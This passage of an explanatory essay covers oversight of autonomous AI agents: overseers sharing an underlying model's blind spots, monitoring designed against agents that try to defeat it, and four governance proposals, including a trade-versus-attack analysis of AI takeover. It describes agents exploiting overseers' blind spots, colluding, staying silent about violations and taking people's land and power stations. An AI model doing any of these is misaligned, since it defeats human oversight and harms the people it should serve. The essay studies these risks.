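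More elaborate methods, such as debates between models, have made progress in experiments. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production, and no known research on how people could oversee the huge amounts of code and experiments that AI agents now produce.

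An AI overseer helps most if its mistakes differ from those of the agents it watches and of the other overseers. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that agents which seem independent may share an underlying model and therefore the same errors. If each overseer misses 10% of violations, two with unrelated weaknesses would together miss 1%, while two copies of one model that miss the same violations would still miss 10%. An agent built on that model might also fail to notice those violations, or might exploit the overseers' blind spots.

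The overseer also has to report what it finds. The silence of the 1,200 agents in July suggests that companies shouldn't expect agents to volunteer this information, though it doesn't prove that an AI monitor would keep quiet, since nobody had asked those agents to report on each other. Some researchers therefore design monitoring on the assumption that the agent, and possibly the monitor, is trying to defeat it. *Comprehension Audits* notes that nobody has yet shown that such methods are enough for a powerful model that may be misaligned.

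If people can't check the AI overseer's reports at least some of the time, they have only shifted the problem from the AI being overseen to the overseer. They would depend on the overseer as a Roman emperor depended on his guards, with no one to protect him if the guards turned against him.

Perfect AI overseers would create a different danger, because governments could use them on people. Kolt worries that AI could let governments detect and punish even the smallest offences. That would prevent enforcement swamping, in which more people break a law than the state can punish. This kind of resistance helped to end Britain's poll tax.

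### Four proposals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes tying AI agents to human owners who are accountable for what the agents do. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars who proposed the A-corp, argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) for giving AI systems some legal rights so that humans and AIs both gain more from peace than from conflict. Törnberg wants researchers to design institutions for groups of AI agents. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

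| Proposal | What it relies on | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable owners | Punishment of people and companies | The owner can't control the agent, can't pay for the harm or wants it to happen |
| Legal rights for AI systems | Agents' gains from trade with people | Agents can take what people offer, or do without it |
| Institutions for agents | Rules, independent reviewers and goals set by people | Agents share the same errors, collude or ignore the rules |
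| Societal resilience | People's ability to limit damage and recover | The damage is too large or too fast to recover from |

Making owners responsible would fit most easily into existing law, because people and companies respond to sanctions in familiar ways. It requires someone to trace each act to an owner, which is the easier of Arbel and colleagues' two tasks. But if a company worth $1 billion releases an agent that could do $50 billion of damage, the threat of a lawsuit covers only 2% of the harm. Compulsory insurance would help, except when the owner wants the harm, as a leader planning an AI-enabled coup would.

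Törnberg proposes seven principles, drawn largely from research on how people share resources and produce reliable knowledge. In a scientific journal for AI agents, for example, operators would have to review other papers before submitting their own. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different kinds of model, and would record their opinions before seeing anyone else's. Responsibility would still rest with identifiable people or organisations. Törnberg accepts that nobody knows whether rules that work for people will work for agents, which can be copied or replaced. He suggests running identical groups of agents under different rules and comparing the results.

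Such experiments would be cheap, and they would be useful because researchers can't replay the history of a real village. Researchers would still have to watch for rules that help agents cooperate in unintended ways. Törnberg notes that openness can make agents easier to hold to account but also help them coordinate without permission. An institution of this kind also needs someone who can exclude an agent that breaks its rules, so it works best for agents that people could already stop.

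Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will largely set the pace of its effects, which would leave time to prepare. A hospital with a recent copy of its records on a disconnected computer can recover from an attack by an agent that nobody catches. Resilience therefore doesn't depend on anyone being stronger or faster than the agent, though it doesn't help if the agent is strong enough to stop the recovery. It also protects against human hackers, which makes it the least controversial of the four proposals. It can be the hardest to pay for, since its benefits are invisible until something goes wrong.

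Salib and Goldstein address that case most directly. They fear that humans and capable AI systems with different goals could each have reason to attack first, because neither could trust the other not to. If AI systems could own property, make enforceable contracts and sue for damage, the two sides could trade, and each would lose the future benefits of trade if either attacked. Like mutual dependence, this way of securing trust doesn't need superior force.

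Suppose an attack would bring the agents 10 at once, while trade with people brings them 1 a year. If an attack ended the gains from trade, agents that cared enough about the next ten years and beyond would keep the peace. But if they could then use machines to do everything people had done for them, they would have the 10 and still get the 1 a year, so trade would give them no reason to hold back. As economists say, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with others, but that gain is relative to leaving each other alone. The agents may still gain more by taking people's land and power stations.

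In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that it is misleading to compare trade between humans and far stronger agents to trade between ants and humans, as people who doubt such trade would happen often do. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning narrow pipes, in exchange for a little food. She thought the main obstacle was that people can't talk to ants, whereas they can talk to AI systems. Her argument is a good answer to the claim that weaker agents have nothing to offer, but it is less reassuring about the terms they would get or how long demand for their work would last. An agent that could design its own machines might find it easier to build a tiny robot to clean the pipes than to negotiate with the ants.
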